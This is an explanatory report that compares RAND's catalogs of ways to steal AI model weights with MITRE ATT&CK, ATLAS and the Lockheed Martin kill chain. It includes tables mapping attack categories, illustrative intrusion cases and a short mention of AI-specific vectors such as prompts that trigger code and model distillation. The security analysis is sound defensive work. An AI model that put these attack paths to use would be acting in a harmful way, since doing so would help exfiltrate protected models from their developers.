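# How catalogs of AI weight theft compare with MITRE ATT&amp;CK and kill-chain models

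## The lists being compared and what each was made for

Catalogs of AI weight theft list the ways someone could steal the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. RAND, a US research organization, published the best-known catalog in May 2024, with 38 entries. Computer security teams already had general models of how intruders work. Two of the best known are the cyber kill chain, which staff at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin described in 2011, and ATT&CK, a public database of intruders' behavior that the nonprofit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE also runs ATLAS, a related database for attacks on AI systems. A single theft could appear in all of these works, but they were made for different purposes, which explains many of the differences between them.

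### Model weights and why a copy is enough

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is the structure engineers fix before training, and weights, which are the numbers training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses "weights" for all the parameters a model learns, including those that engineers call biases. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, take up terabytes of storage.

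Someone who has copied that file needs only two more things to use it. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are pieces of words; four make about three words). The other is the architecture, which an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights. For training, RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The GPT-4 sum would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens at RAND's price for running a model. These figures are from 2024, and newer models have long overtaken both, but they give an idea of how much a thief saves.

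The developer also loses control over how a stolen copy is used. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban users, but it cannot do this to someone running stolen weights on private hardware, and it cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, "and arguably two," of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

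*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability." But know-how is much easier to take than weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of numbers, and most people who work with a model never need to read the full weights directly. RAND concentrated on weights partly because it considered them both the most valuable thing to steal and one of the more practical things to protect.

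### The RAND catalog

RAND wrote for the security teams of AI companies and for the policymakers who have to judge those companies' promises. Several developers had already published voluntary policies that set stronger security for more capable models. These policies often identified the kind of attacker a model should withstand, but did not yet specify the security measures needed. RAND wanted both groups to share an understanding of how an organization's measures "translate into actual security." Its team drew on published literature and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security and two specialists in insider threats.

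The RAND catalog lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is one way for an attacker to get closer to the weights. When RAND asked experts how feasible a vector was, it told them to count an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The catalog covers only theft, copying and mimicry, so it omits attacks that corrupt a model, such as poisoning its training data.

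| RAND category | Vectors | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, from old ones with a published fix to "zero-days" that the vendor does not yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking people into giving up access, cracking passwords, using exposed credentials, widening access already gained |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Flaws, deliberate backdoors or leaked secrets in the systems that decide who gets in |
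| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies of the data, less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Flaws or sabotage in machine-learning software, prompts that trigger code, imitating a model from its outputs |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching networks cut off from the internet, reading signals that equipment leaks, wiretaps |
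| Unauthorized physical access to systems | 7 | Planted devices, evading building security, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Getting in through equipment, services, outside code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressure on the organization, access that the organization itself approved |

The first four rows contain 15 of the 38 vectors, which RAND treats as ordinary digital security concerns. The experts disagreed little about how feasible those attacks are, but far more about the physical, human and supply-chain vectors, which many security professionals seldom deal with. RAND says it divided the list into categories "primarily for readability," and some of them overlap considerably.

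RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by people, time, money and existing access. An OC1 operation is roughly one person with limited professional skill who spends several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a single capable professional with several weeks, $10,000 and some existing attack infrastructure. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. The class also includes insiders, who have much less money and expertise but much better access. OC4 is about 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical operations, with a year, $10 million and state backing. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 is about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. The most capable states reserve such operations for a handful of targets. RAND matched these classes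 to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so that a system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart an OC3 attacker. Experts rated how feasible each attack vector is for each class on a scale from 1 to 5, and RAND generally put a protective measure at the lowest level where the matching attacker scored above 1. RAND claims less for SL5, which it describes as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

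RAND extended the scheme from weights to know-how in July 2026. The Insights catalog, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, has 44 vectors in the same nine categories and uses the same attacker classes. Most of the vectors come from the earlier list, but six are new, including drawing ideas out of employees in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE first developed ATT&CK to help test intrusion detection. In 2010 it started a research program called FMX, in which researchers used a live part of the company's own network to find better ways to detect intruders who had already got in. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe how one team imitated real hacking groups while another tried to detect it. Success was measured mainly by how well the defenders were "detecting documented adversary behavior," so the researchers needed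 an organized record of that behavior. They made the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks, and released it to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE later added Mac and Linux computers, and then cloud services.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains ATT&CK's terms using the example of credential theft. A tactic is the adversary's immediate goal, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as dumping credentials from an operating system. A sub-technique is a more specific form of the technique, such as dumping them from a particular credential store in Windows. A procedure is what an adversary did in a real case, including the tools used, and it can combine several techniques. MITRE displays the techniques in a matrix, grouped by tactic. A technique appears under more than one tactic if it serves more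 than one goal.

The database has grown a great deal. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 20, released on October 13, list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise matrix, which covers company networks and the cloud. (Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own, smaller matrices.) The fifteenth tactic dates from April, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026) for version 19. The Enterprise part also has entries on 178 hacking groups, 842 pieces of software, 44 types of mitigation and 703 detection strategies. A security team can look up a technique to find out who has used it and what might prevent it.

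Many organizations now use ATT&CK as a common vocabulary. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80 percent of North American organizations called it critical or very important to their security operations. Anthropic used ATT&CK to sort the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI use under all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had before the April split.

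ATT&CK focused on information theft from early on. Strom and colleagues write that its tactics historically dealt with adversaries who wanted to breach confidentiality, and that MITRE added Impact, a tactic for sabotage and disruption, only in 2019. The first version treated gathering data and removing it as one tactic, Exfiltration. MITRE later made Collection a separate tactic because an intruder may do the two things at different times and a defender can detect them in different places. So RAND did not need a new list merely because its subject was theft. But ATT&CK concentrates on outsiders who break into computer networks and operate there. Strom and colleagues say it is "not an exhaustive enumeration of attack vectors against software" and warn readers against using it as a checklist.

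### The kill chain

A kill chain is a model that divides an attack into ordered stages. The term comes from US military targeting, whose stages are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planners call the process a chain because a failure at any point interrupts all of it. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea from the other side. Working at Lockheed Martin, they set out the stages that an intruder has to complete, so that a defender could stop the intruder at one of them. They had in mind well-funded groups that came back again and again for sensitive information, and that antivirus software and patching did not keep out. Their chain has seven stages:

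1. Reconnaissance: the intruders research and choose targets, for instance by collecting names and email addresses from conference proceedings.
2. Weaponization: they combine malicious software with a means of exploiting a flaw, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: they send the result to the target. Lockheed Martin's incident team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB drives between 2004 and 2010.
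4. Exploitation: the intruders' code runs, because of a software flaw or because a user was fooled.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor, so that the intruders keep their access.
6. Command and control: the infected machine connects to a server outside, and the intruders can now operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruders do what they came for, which is typically to collect data and copy it out.

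Taking a weight file would belong to stage seven, but the model is meant to focus defenders on the earlier stages. Hutchins and colleagues drew up a table of the stages against six kinds of response: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. For example, at the exploitation stage, a patch denies the intruder the flaw, and monitoring software on the machine may detect the attempt. An empty cell shows a gap where the defender might want to invest. They concluded that "just one mitigation breaks the chain," and that persistent intruders therefore have no inherent advantage, since the defender learns from each failed attempt about tools the intruders will try to use again.

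The seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain are too broad to describe particular actions in much detail, so Strom and colleagues class it as a high-level model. They put ATT&CK at a middle level, above databases of individual exploits and malware. The kill chain has a fixed sequence, but MITRE leaves ATT&CK's tactics unordered because an adversary's goals change during an operation and some tactics may never come up. In 2017 Paul Pols, working with the security company Fox-IT and Leiden University, combined elements of both in *The Unified Kill Chain*. His model still orders an attack from beginning to end, but it uses a much finer set of tactics than Lockheed Martin's seven stages. Microsoft describes it as having 18 stages.

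### Why RAND used a structure of its own

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. Like ATT&CK, ATLAS has tactics and techniques. Its September 2025 edition had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), and MITRE has enlarged it since.

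RAND drew on both databases. It writes that ATT&CK influenced how it structured its attack vectors, "directly and indirectly," and that ATLAS had a similar influence for attacks specific to AI. It also describes its vectors as a subset of the kill chain. But it adopted none of these structures, explaining that its goals differed too much from those of the MITRE frameworks and that its own list let it concentrate on protecting weights from theft. It also wanted to spare readers outside the security industry "unnecessary additional terminology and structure." Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made the same decision and used only the structure of the first RAND report, to avoid anchoring on earlier terms and assumptions.

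These are reasonable grounds. A legislator or a company director can read RAND's nine categories in a minute or two, which nobody could do with 227 techniques. RAND also wanted to work out how to protect one kind of asset, including against attackers whose best operations never become public, and a database of documented behavior is not built for that. But RAND's list may be less useful to security teams that already sort their alerts and exercises by ATT&CK technique, because its vectors carry no technique numbers. Elsewhere in the report, RAND chose not to arrange its protective measures by the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards institute NIST, but it added a mapping between the two for readers who know the NIST categories. It describes no such mapping from its attack vectors to ATT&CK. The comparison therefore has to establish what RAND gained by starting its own list and what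 it lost by not using the structure and supporting material that security teams already use.

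## What counts as one entry on a list

If a caller pretends to be from an AI company's IT department and talks an engineer into giving up a password, someone compiling a list of attacks could record this as an action (tricking the engineer), a goal (getting a working login), a stage of the operation (after choosing a target and before copying the weights), or a weakness that let the attack succeed (the company let staff log in with a password alone). All four descriptions are correct, but a list of actions and a list of weaknesses will have different lengths and gaps, even if both describe the same crimes.

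| Kind of entry | Example from a weight theft | Where such entries appear |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Cracking an administrator's password | ATT&CK techniques, many RAND vectors |
| Goal | Obtaining credentials | ATT&CK tactics |
| Stage in time | Delivering malicious code, before it runs | The kill chain |
| Weakness of the defender | A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server | Some RAND vectors |

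### How ATT&CK and the kill chain sort attacks

ATT&CK sorts actions (its techniques) under goals (its tactics). The same action can fall under different techniques depending on its goal. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files. An intruder may run the same command to escape detection or to do damage, but ATT&CK has one technique for removing traces and another for destroying data.

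ATT&CK does not give weaknesses their own entries. A technique may depend on a weakness, as an attack on a public website depends on vulnerable software, but the entry is for the attack. MITRE lists software flaws in a separate catalog, CWE, and Strom and colleagues refer readers to it.

Lockheed Martin's kill chain sorts intruders' actions by when they happen in an attack. Its delivery stage includes email attachments, infected websites and USB drives, which have little in common except that intruders use them after preparing their malicious code and before it runs. A defender who knows the stage knows how far an intrusion has got, but not much about how the intruders managed it.

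Goals and stages are hard to separate fully because some goals come early in any operation. MITRE used to make a division by time, with a separate collection, PRE-ATT&CK, for what adversaries do before they enter a network. In October 2020 MITRE replaced it with two new tactics in the Enterprise matrix. One of them, Reconnaissance, has the same name as Lockheed Martin's first stage.

### RAND's mixed principles

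The nine RAND categories follow several principles. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept the categories for the Insights catalog, say they group some vectors by target (undermining the access control system), some by method (human intelligence) and some by the access required (nontrivial access to data or networks), depending on which is "most operationally useful." The category of AI-specific vectors uses another principle, the kind of system under attack. RAND describes two of the five vectors in that category as special cases of other categories. Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software is a form of running unauthorized code, and sabotaging that software before it reaches the developer is a form of supply chain attack.

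The individual vectors are just as varied. Password cracking is an action. "Direct access to zero-days at scale" is a resource that a state may have, for example because its law requires people who find software flaws to report them to the government first. "Vendors with access to information" is a group of companies.

The other three vectors for running unauthorized code all describe the same action, exploiting a software flaw. They differ in whether the vendor has patched the flaw, failed to fix it fully, or not yet heard of it (a zero-day). An attack can therefore move from one entry to another without the attacker doing anything differently. For example, attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, as a zero-day for months before its disclosure in 2014. But RAND lists it among flaws with a patch, because so many systems remained vulnerable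 afterwards.

RAND's catalog does not order vectors by when they occur in an attack. RAND defines the kill chain as "the set of all actions taken by attackers" in an operation, and a set has no order. Some vectors could be used at either the start or the end of a theft. For example, an attacker might use a wiretap at the start to pick up a password, or at the end to capture the weights in transit.

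### Stuxnet, Rubicon and the forgotten copy

RAND illustrates its vectors with real cases, some of which appear under more than one vector. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, appears under three in RAND's appendix. It is an example of individual zero-days because it used at least four, and of direct physical access because, according to a press report, a mechanic plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's device. It is also an example of attacks through vendors because the operation reportedly set up front companies to get that mechanic into the plant, and attacked five vendors beforehand.

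These placements are not much of a problem, because Stuxnet was a long operation and the three vectors describe different things its operators did. Any list of single steps should split up such an operation. The front companies are harder to classify. The Insights catalog has a vector called "front operations and ruses" for attackers who create fake suppliers or contractors, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention Stuxnet's front companies under vendors with access to information.

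Operation Rubicon is a more awkward case because RAND lists the same scheme in two places. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products, which gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries. RAND lists this under intentional backdoors in the access control system and also under supply chain attacks on the services and equipment an organization uses. It acknowledges that backdoors and supply chain attacks overlap, but distinguishes them by saying that the backdoor vector concerns undermining cryptography, while supply chain attacks aim to get into systems and networks, usually to run code.

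By that rule, Rubicon seems to belong only under backdoors. It is also listed under equipment, presumably because a security team about to buy equipment would want to find it there. The Insights catalog has no separate vector for backdoors, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention Rubicon only once, under services and equipment.

The vector that RAND calls "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" describes a situation rather than an action. The security team does not protect, or does not know about, a backup, a checkpoint left over from training, or a researcher's temporary copy. One of RAND's examples is a USB stick with details of Heathrow Airport's security, including patrols and camera locations, which an employee dropped in the street in 2017.

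Another example is the theft of a laptop with personal data on 17.5 million American veterans and service members from an employee of the Department of Veterans Affairs. RAND has a separate vector for stealing a laptop, physical access to devices in other locations. So this theft fits two entries, one for the thief's action and one for what the department had allowed.

A stray copy of the weights is an odd item on a list of attacks because it is not an action. It may still be one of the more useful entries for a defender, since it is a reason to look for forgotten copies before anyone has worked out how a thief would reach them. A list of actions alone would have to repeat that advice under every way of reaching a copy.

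### Whether categories should exclude one another

A critic could say that all this makes for a badly built taxonomy, and that proper categories exclude one another and together cover everything. The argument runs as follows:

1. People use a list of attacks to count things, such as incidents of each type, and to check their defenses for gaps.
2. The counts add up only if each attack falls into no more than one category. If Rubicon goes into two, a tally by category comes to more than the number of incidents.
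3. The check for gaps is complete only if every possible attack falls into at least one category. Otherwise a company can work through the whole list and still be open to an attack that has no place on it.
4. Someone who divides by a single principle can meet both conditions. Mixing principles invites overlap, because an attack can match one category by its method and another by its target.
5. Whoever compiles the list should therefore choose one principle and divide by it completely.

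RAND replies that its categories exist mainly to help the reader, so nobody needs to count by them. It assigns feasibility scores and protective measures to vectors, not categories. This is a fair answer for the categories, but it doesn't cover the vectors, which RAND does count. RAND points out that eight of the 38 vectors are likely infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. If it had merged two of those eight into one entry, the count would be seven, with no change in what any state can do.

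None of these lists is exhaustive. RAND calls its vectors "illustrative" and assumes there are others that security experts have not yet discovered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their list as a starting point. A list can also be complete without being useful. A company could not plan its security around the categories "attacks over a network" and "all other attacks", even though they cover every attack without overlapping.

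ATT&CK deliberately allows a technique to belong to more than one tactic. In process injection, an intruder loads malicious code into a legitimate program that is already running. This can hide the code and give it the program's permissions, so Strom and colleagues placed the technique under two tactics, Defense Evasion (since split in two) and Privilege Escalation. Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a set of course notes, presents ATT&CK as a three-level hierarchy of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. This is a good first picture, but only the lower two levels form a strict hierarchy, because each sub-technique has just one parent technique.

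One piece of behavior can also match several techniques. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder who controls malware through web traffic on port 8088, which is not a standard port for that traffic. An analyst should record both the web protocol and the nonstandard port, because defenders may need different data and countermeasures for each.

ATT&CK documents its overlaps better than the RAND catalog does. Every technique has a unique identifier. MITRE's *ATT&CK Specification Overview* defines each technique or sub-technique as a database object, with a separate record linking each sub-technique to its parent. A program can therefore count process injection once, however many tactics it serves. RAND mentions overlaps only in passing, for instance that physical access "can be thought of as a subcategory" of nontrivial access to data or networks, so a reader sorting thefts by RAND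 vector would have to decide each doubtful case on their own.

So the critic has a point about overlap if the list is used for statistics. But listing Rubicon twice does little harm when readers are working out what to protect, and a strict rule against overlap could leave it out of the place where a particular reader looks.

### When a variation becomes a separate entry

Compilers also have to decide how finely to divide attacks into entries. RAND, for example, made access to zero-days "at scale" a separate vector, even though an attacker with many zero-days does the same things as an attacker with one. Its reason was that a defense adequate against someone with two zero-days, such as monitoring software and a few extra layers of protection, may fail against someone with 50.

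Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later turned this sort of reasoning into an explicit test. They examined whether each possible vector:

1. directly helps an attacker to reach or learn the insights;
2. is feasible, or has evidence to support the claim that it is;
3. requires security measures distinct from those for other vectors;
4. differs from the vectors in the RAND catalog, or needs changes before it applies to insights;
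5. is something that security professionals can clearly distinguish.

The requirement of distinct security measures probably determines most of the divisions between entries. Whether two attacks share an entry depends on whether the same defense stops both, more than on how alike they look. An attacker can read a researcher's screen over the researcher's shoulder, through a window with a telescope, or with a hidden camera in the room. The information is the same each time, but the Insights catalog has separate vectors for shoulder surfing, external surveillance and internal surveillance, since a window blind, for instance, doesn't block a camera inside the room. All three are among the six vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark as new. They identified these six when experts called for defensive measures with no direct counterpart in the protection of weights.

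The new report also describes nine special forms of existing vectors that were judged not to need their own entries. Including them would have brought the catalog from 44 vectors to 53. The comparison with the RAND catalog cannot have been a strict condition for entry, since most of the 44 vectors come from that catalog and not all of them needed substantial changes. The comparison more likely helped to identify what the new report had to explain.

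MITRE takes a similar approach but weighs more factors. To decide whether a behavior deserves its own technique, Strom and colleagues consider its objective, how the adversary performs it, who uses it, what it requires, how defenders can detect it and how they can prevent it. Detection is a separate factor, which fits ATT&CK's origin as an aid to testing detection.

MITRE considered, for example, whether SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a badly secured web form, should be its own technique. It is very common and has many variants, but defenders detect and prevent the variants in much the same way, and all of them exploit a flaw in a web application. MITRE therefore made SQL injection a detail of a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. It applied the same test to process injection and made it a technique, with its variants as sub-techniques.

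With a rule based on defenses, the compiler must still decide what counts as one defense. The Insights catalog lists bribery, extortion and seduction as three vectors, although a single program for spotting employees under pressure might help against all of them. A compiler who counted that program as one defense could merge the three, while one who divided it into financial checks, support for threatened staff and advice on personal contacts could keep them separate. The rule makes the compilers' reasoning easier to follow, but two careful teams could apply it and produce lists of different lengths.

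### Why the totals do not compare

ATT&CK's 227 techniques and RAND's 38 vectors are different kinds of entries, so ATT&CK doesn't necessarily cover about six times as much. RAND's vectors include actions, resources and weaknesses, while ATT&CK's techniques are behaviors at a middle level of detail. MITRE counts sub-techniques, software and campaigns separately. RAND has no such separate counts, and it mentions tools and operations as examples within its vectors.

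Entries on the same list also differ greatly in breadth. One RAND vector, for services and equipment, covers computers, AI chips, the wiring in the walls, printers, security keys, operating systems and chat software. Another, social engineering, ranges from mass phishing emails to a scheme built around a single executive. Armed break-in has its own entry, even though RAND describes it as a variation on direct physical access.

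A list's total depends heavily on its counting rule, as ATT&CK's history shows. The Enterprise matrix had 266 techniques before MITRE introduced sub-techniques in July 2020, according to *MITRE ATT&CK July 2020 Update* (2020), an article by the security vendor Tripwire.

| Enterprise ATT&CK | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July 2020 change | 266 | none |
| October 2020 (version 8) | 177 | 348 |
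| April 2026 (version 19) | 222 | 475 |
| October 2026 (version 20) | 227 | 479 |

The number of techniques fell by a third in 2020, although adversaries had not lost any methods and MITRE had added two tactics for the preparation of attacks in the meantime. Strom and colleagues explain that some techniques had been very broad and others very narrow, and that MITRE wanted to even them out and reduce them to a manageable number. Adding techniques and sub-techniques together gives 525 for October 2020, nearly double the old figure, but that total would be no better a measure of what adversaries could do.

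The number of tactics also depends on how MITRE divides them. When MITRE split Defense Evasion, the total rose by one, although intruders had not acquired a new goal. The small rise from April to October 2026 is easier to interpret because the structure stayed the same.

Only 30 of the 38 vectors on the older list appear among the 44 on the newer one under the same or nearly the same name. The other eight are missing, including password cracking, intentional backdoors and model distillation (training an imitation of a model on its answers). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the newer list as 38 inherited vectors plus six new ones, but 14 of its vectors have no namesake on the older list: the six that the report marks as new, and eight more.

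Some of those eight look like pieces of older material. In 2024, RAND had already mentioned seduction in its introduction to human intelligence, without making it a vector, and had described front companies under vendors. This may be why the later team counted both as inherited. The increase of six is the net result of a good deal of dropping, splitting and adding.

This matters when a company reports its progress as a score. A developer that had dealt with 34 of the 38 RAND vectors could truthfully say it had covered 89 percent of the list, but the remaining four might include the one a capable attacker would choose. A high score on ATT&CK can also leave gaps because, as Strom and colleagues point out, a single technique can have many procedures that no defender can know in advance. It is more informative to check whether each list includes a particular attack, and where.

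## The nine weight-theft categories matched to ATT&CK

A security team needs a mapping to find an attack from one list on the other, but neither RAND nor MITRE appears to have published one. MITRE has done something similar for ATLAS, whose data file links tactics such as Initial Access to the corresponding ATT&CK tactics. The nearest equivalent for RAND's work is a RAND tool that links measures for protecting weights, such as encrypting them, to threat lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The mapping below is original to this report and rests on a comparison of RAND's definitions with ATT&CK's. Neither organization has endorsed it, and another analyst might well move a row or two.

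A category's match is "close" if ATT&CK has techniques for the same actions as most of the category's vectors, "partial" if it has them for only some, and "none" if it covers at most the preparation. Techniques appear by name because MITRE changed some of their numbers in 2026.

| RAND category | Nearest ATT&CK tactics | Nearest techniques | Kill-chain stage | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation | Exploit Public-Facing Application; Exploitation for Client Execution; Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | Exploitation | Close |
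| Compromising existing credentials | Credential Access, Initial Access | Social Engineering; Brute Force; Unsecured Credentials; OS Credential Dumping; Valid Accounts | Exploitation; actions on objectives | Close |
| Undermining the access control system itself | Credential Access, Defense Impairment, Resource Development | Modify Authentication Process; Forge Web Credentials; Subvert Trust Controls; Obtain Capabilities | Weaponization; exploitation | Partial |
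| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | Initial Access, Collection | Valid Accounts; External Remote Services; Data from Cloud Storage | Reconnaissance; actions on objectives | Partial |
| AI-specific attack vectors | Initial Access, Execution | Exploitation for Client Execution; Supply Chain Compromise | Exploitation, for vectors that run code | Partial |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Credential Access, Lateral Movement | Network Sniffing; Replication Through Removable Media | Delivery; actions on objectives | Partial |
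| Unauthorized physical access to systems | Initial Access | Hardware Additions; Replication Through Removable Media | Delivery | Partial |
| Supply chain attacks | Initial Access | Supply Chain Compromise; Trusted Relationship | Delivery | Close |
| Human intelligence | Reconnaissance | Query Public AI Services, for material to use in extortion | Reconnaissance | None |

The three categories with a close match contain 11 of RAND's 38 vectors. The five categories with a partial match contain 22, and human intelligence contains the remaining five vectors. The AI-specific row is the most likely to change, since MITRE added AI-focused techniques to the Enterprise matrix in version 20. In the physical row, ATT&CK covers planted devices but not armed break-ins. In the human intelligence row, it covers research that might help someone blackmail an employee, but not the blackmail itself.

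Lockheed Martin's stages fit RAND's categories loosely. In the kill chain, intruders deliver malicious code and then run it, so exploiting a software flaw has an obvious place. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not deliver any code. Hutchins and colleagues also put movement between machines in the last stage, actions on objectives, so that stage includes some RAND vectors that have little to do with copying files.

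### Flaws in software

RAND distinguishes four vectors for running unauthorized code by whether a flaw has a patch and how many unknown flaws the attacker has. ATT&CK sorts the same attacks by what the attacker uses the flaw to do. MITRE lists seven uses of an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw: breaking into a public-facing server, running code on a user's machine, gaining higher permissions, hiding, stealing credentials, reaching another machine, and disrupting an application or system. Version 19 added another, breaking the target's defenses.

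A single ATT&CK technique can include attacks that RAND puts in separate categories. *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* lists Whitefly, a group that used an open-source tool to exploit a known Windows flaw on unpatched computers, and UNC3886, a group that used a zero-day to run privileged commands inside virtual machines. RAND would put Whitefly's attack under flaws with a patch and UNC3886's under individual zero-days. *Exploitation for Client Execution* also includes both kinds of attack, one using a known flaw in the compression program WinRAR and another using a zero-day in Adobe Flash.

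ATT&CK records how attackers obtain exploits under a separate tactic, Resource Development. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) covers attackers who write their own exploits, or who hire a contractor and keep the result largely to themselves for a time. The technique Obtain Capabilities covers buying, stealing and downloading exploits. Its sub-technique for acquiring information about vulnerabilities includes access to closed vulnerability databases, which is ATT&CK's closest match to RAND's "direct access to zero-days at scale".

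| How the attacker gets the flaw | RAND vector | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a ready-made exploit for a known flaw | Patch exists, or not fully patched | Obtain Capabilities: Exploits |
| Adapts public code for a known flaw | Patch exists, or not fully patched | Develop Capabilities: Exploits |
| Buys a zero-day | Individual zero-days | Obtain Capabilities: Exploits |
| Finds a zero-day without outside help | Individual zero-days | Develop Capabilities: Exploits |
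| Has regular access to flaws that vendors have not yet fixed | Zero-days at scale | Obtain Capabilities: Vulnerabilities |

RAND treats a zero-day bought on a market, which it prices at $10,000 to $2.5 million, much like one the attacker found. It notes that the source may not matter directly to a defender, although attackers can usually keep their own discoveries secret for longer. ATT&CK lists buying and finding separately, but MITRE's examples under Develop Capabilities include both the group Volt Typhoon, for using zero-days, and the group Leviathan, for quickly adapting public code that demonstrated new flaws. RAND would separate these two, because a company that installs patches promptly can stop many attacks that use publicly known flaws but few that use zero-days.

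RAND's division is more useful for choosing protection. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center that MITRE runs with industry partners, has scored how well security products cover ATT&CK techniques. It gave Amazon's AWS Security Hub a "Partial" score for Exploitation for Privilege Escalation because the product's checks report missing patches for known flaws but cannot detect zero-days. Someone who sees only the score would not know which attacks the product misses. RAND lists the two kinds of flaw separately, so the product would get credit for flaws with a patch but not for zero-days.

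RAND's separate vector for flaws that are public but not fully fixed is also useful, because a company can install every update and still be exposed to them. For example, attackers first exploited ProxyNotShell, a flaw in Microsoft's email software, as a zero-day, then exploited it on a large scale during the months Microsoft took to fix it properly. A company that measures its security by how quickly it installs updates would have missed this exposure the whole time.

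ATT&CK is more useful for detection. MITRE says a company can do little to stop someone from acquiring an exploit, because this happens outside the company's network and mostly out of its sight. MITRE advises defenders to look for the exploit's use instead, and ATT&CK sorts those uses into techniques by where they would show up. An exploit against a web server and one against an engineer's browser leave traces in different places, even if both are zero-days.

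RAND reports that experts disagreed particularly about two vectors, zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drop zero-days at scale from the Insights catalog but keep RAND's other three vectors for running unauthorized code. Across the four digital categories, they reduce RAND's 15 vectors to 10, so their catalog is further from ATT&CK's level of detail.

### Stolen passwords and keys

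ATT&CK divides credential theft into much finer categories than RAND does. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster of the matrix from a year before the RAND catalog, lists 17 techniques under Credential Access alone, while RAND has four vectors for all of credential theft.

The vector "expanding illegitimate access" shows the difference best. RAND illustrates it with these cases, among others:

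- Attackers broke into a poorly protected test server belonging to the Sands hotel company and extracted a senior engineer's credentials from it. In ATT&CK this is OS Credential Dumping.
- Attackers installed a program that recorded keystrokes on the home computer of an employee of LastPass, a password manager. This is Input Capture.
- Attackers got into Dropbox in 2012 with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn, which had suffered a leak. This is credential stuffing, a sub-technique of Brute Force, or simply the use of a valid account.
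- Attackers reached the retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to its network. This is Trusted Relationship.

These cases call for different defenses. Software that monitors a computer's memory might have caught the theft at Sands, but it would not have helped Dropbox, whose employee's password leaked from another company. A team that wants to know how intruders widen their access would do better to consult ATT&CK.

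RAND has one vector for guessing and cracking passwords, and it reports that 6 percent of passwords come from the 1,000 most common ones. ATT&CK splits these attacks into separate sub-techniques for guessing at a login page, trying one common password on many accounts, and cracking a stolen file of scrambled passwords. Guessing at a login page produces failed logins that the defender can count. Cracking happens on the attacker's computer, so the defender sees nothing until the attacker logs in with the right password.

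RAND adds a warning that a list of techniques lacks. Its experts said that, even in systems with several layers of protection, a few people may have emergency or "break glass" access to everything, including all the encryption keys. They might work in operations, the legal department or a law enforcement role, and some know little about technology. In ATT&CK, abuse of such an account would fall under Valid Accounts, along with abuse of any other login, so a developer reading that entry might not think to check which nontechnical staff can decrypt the weights.

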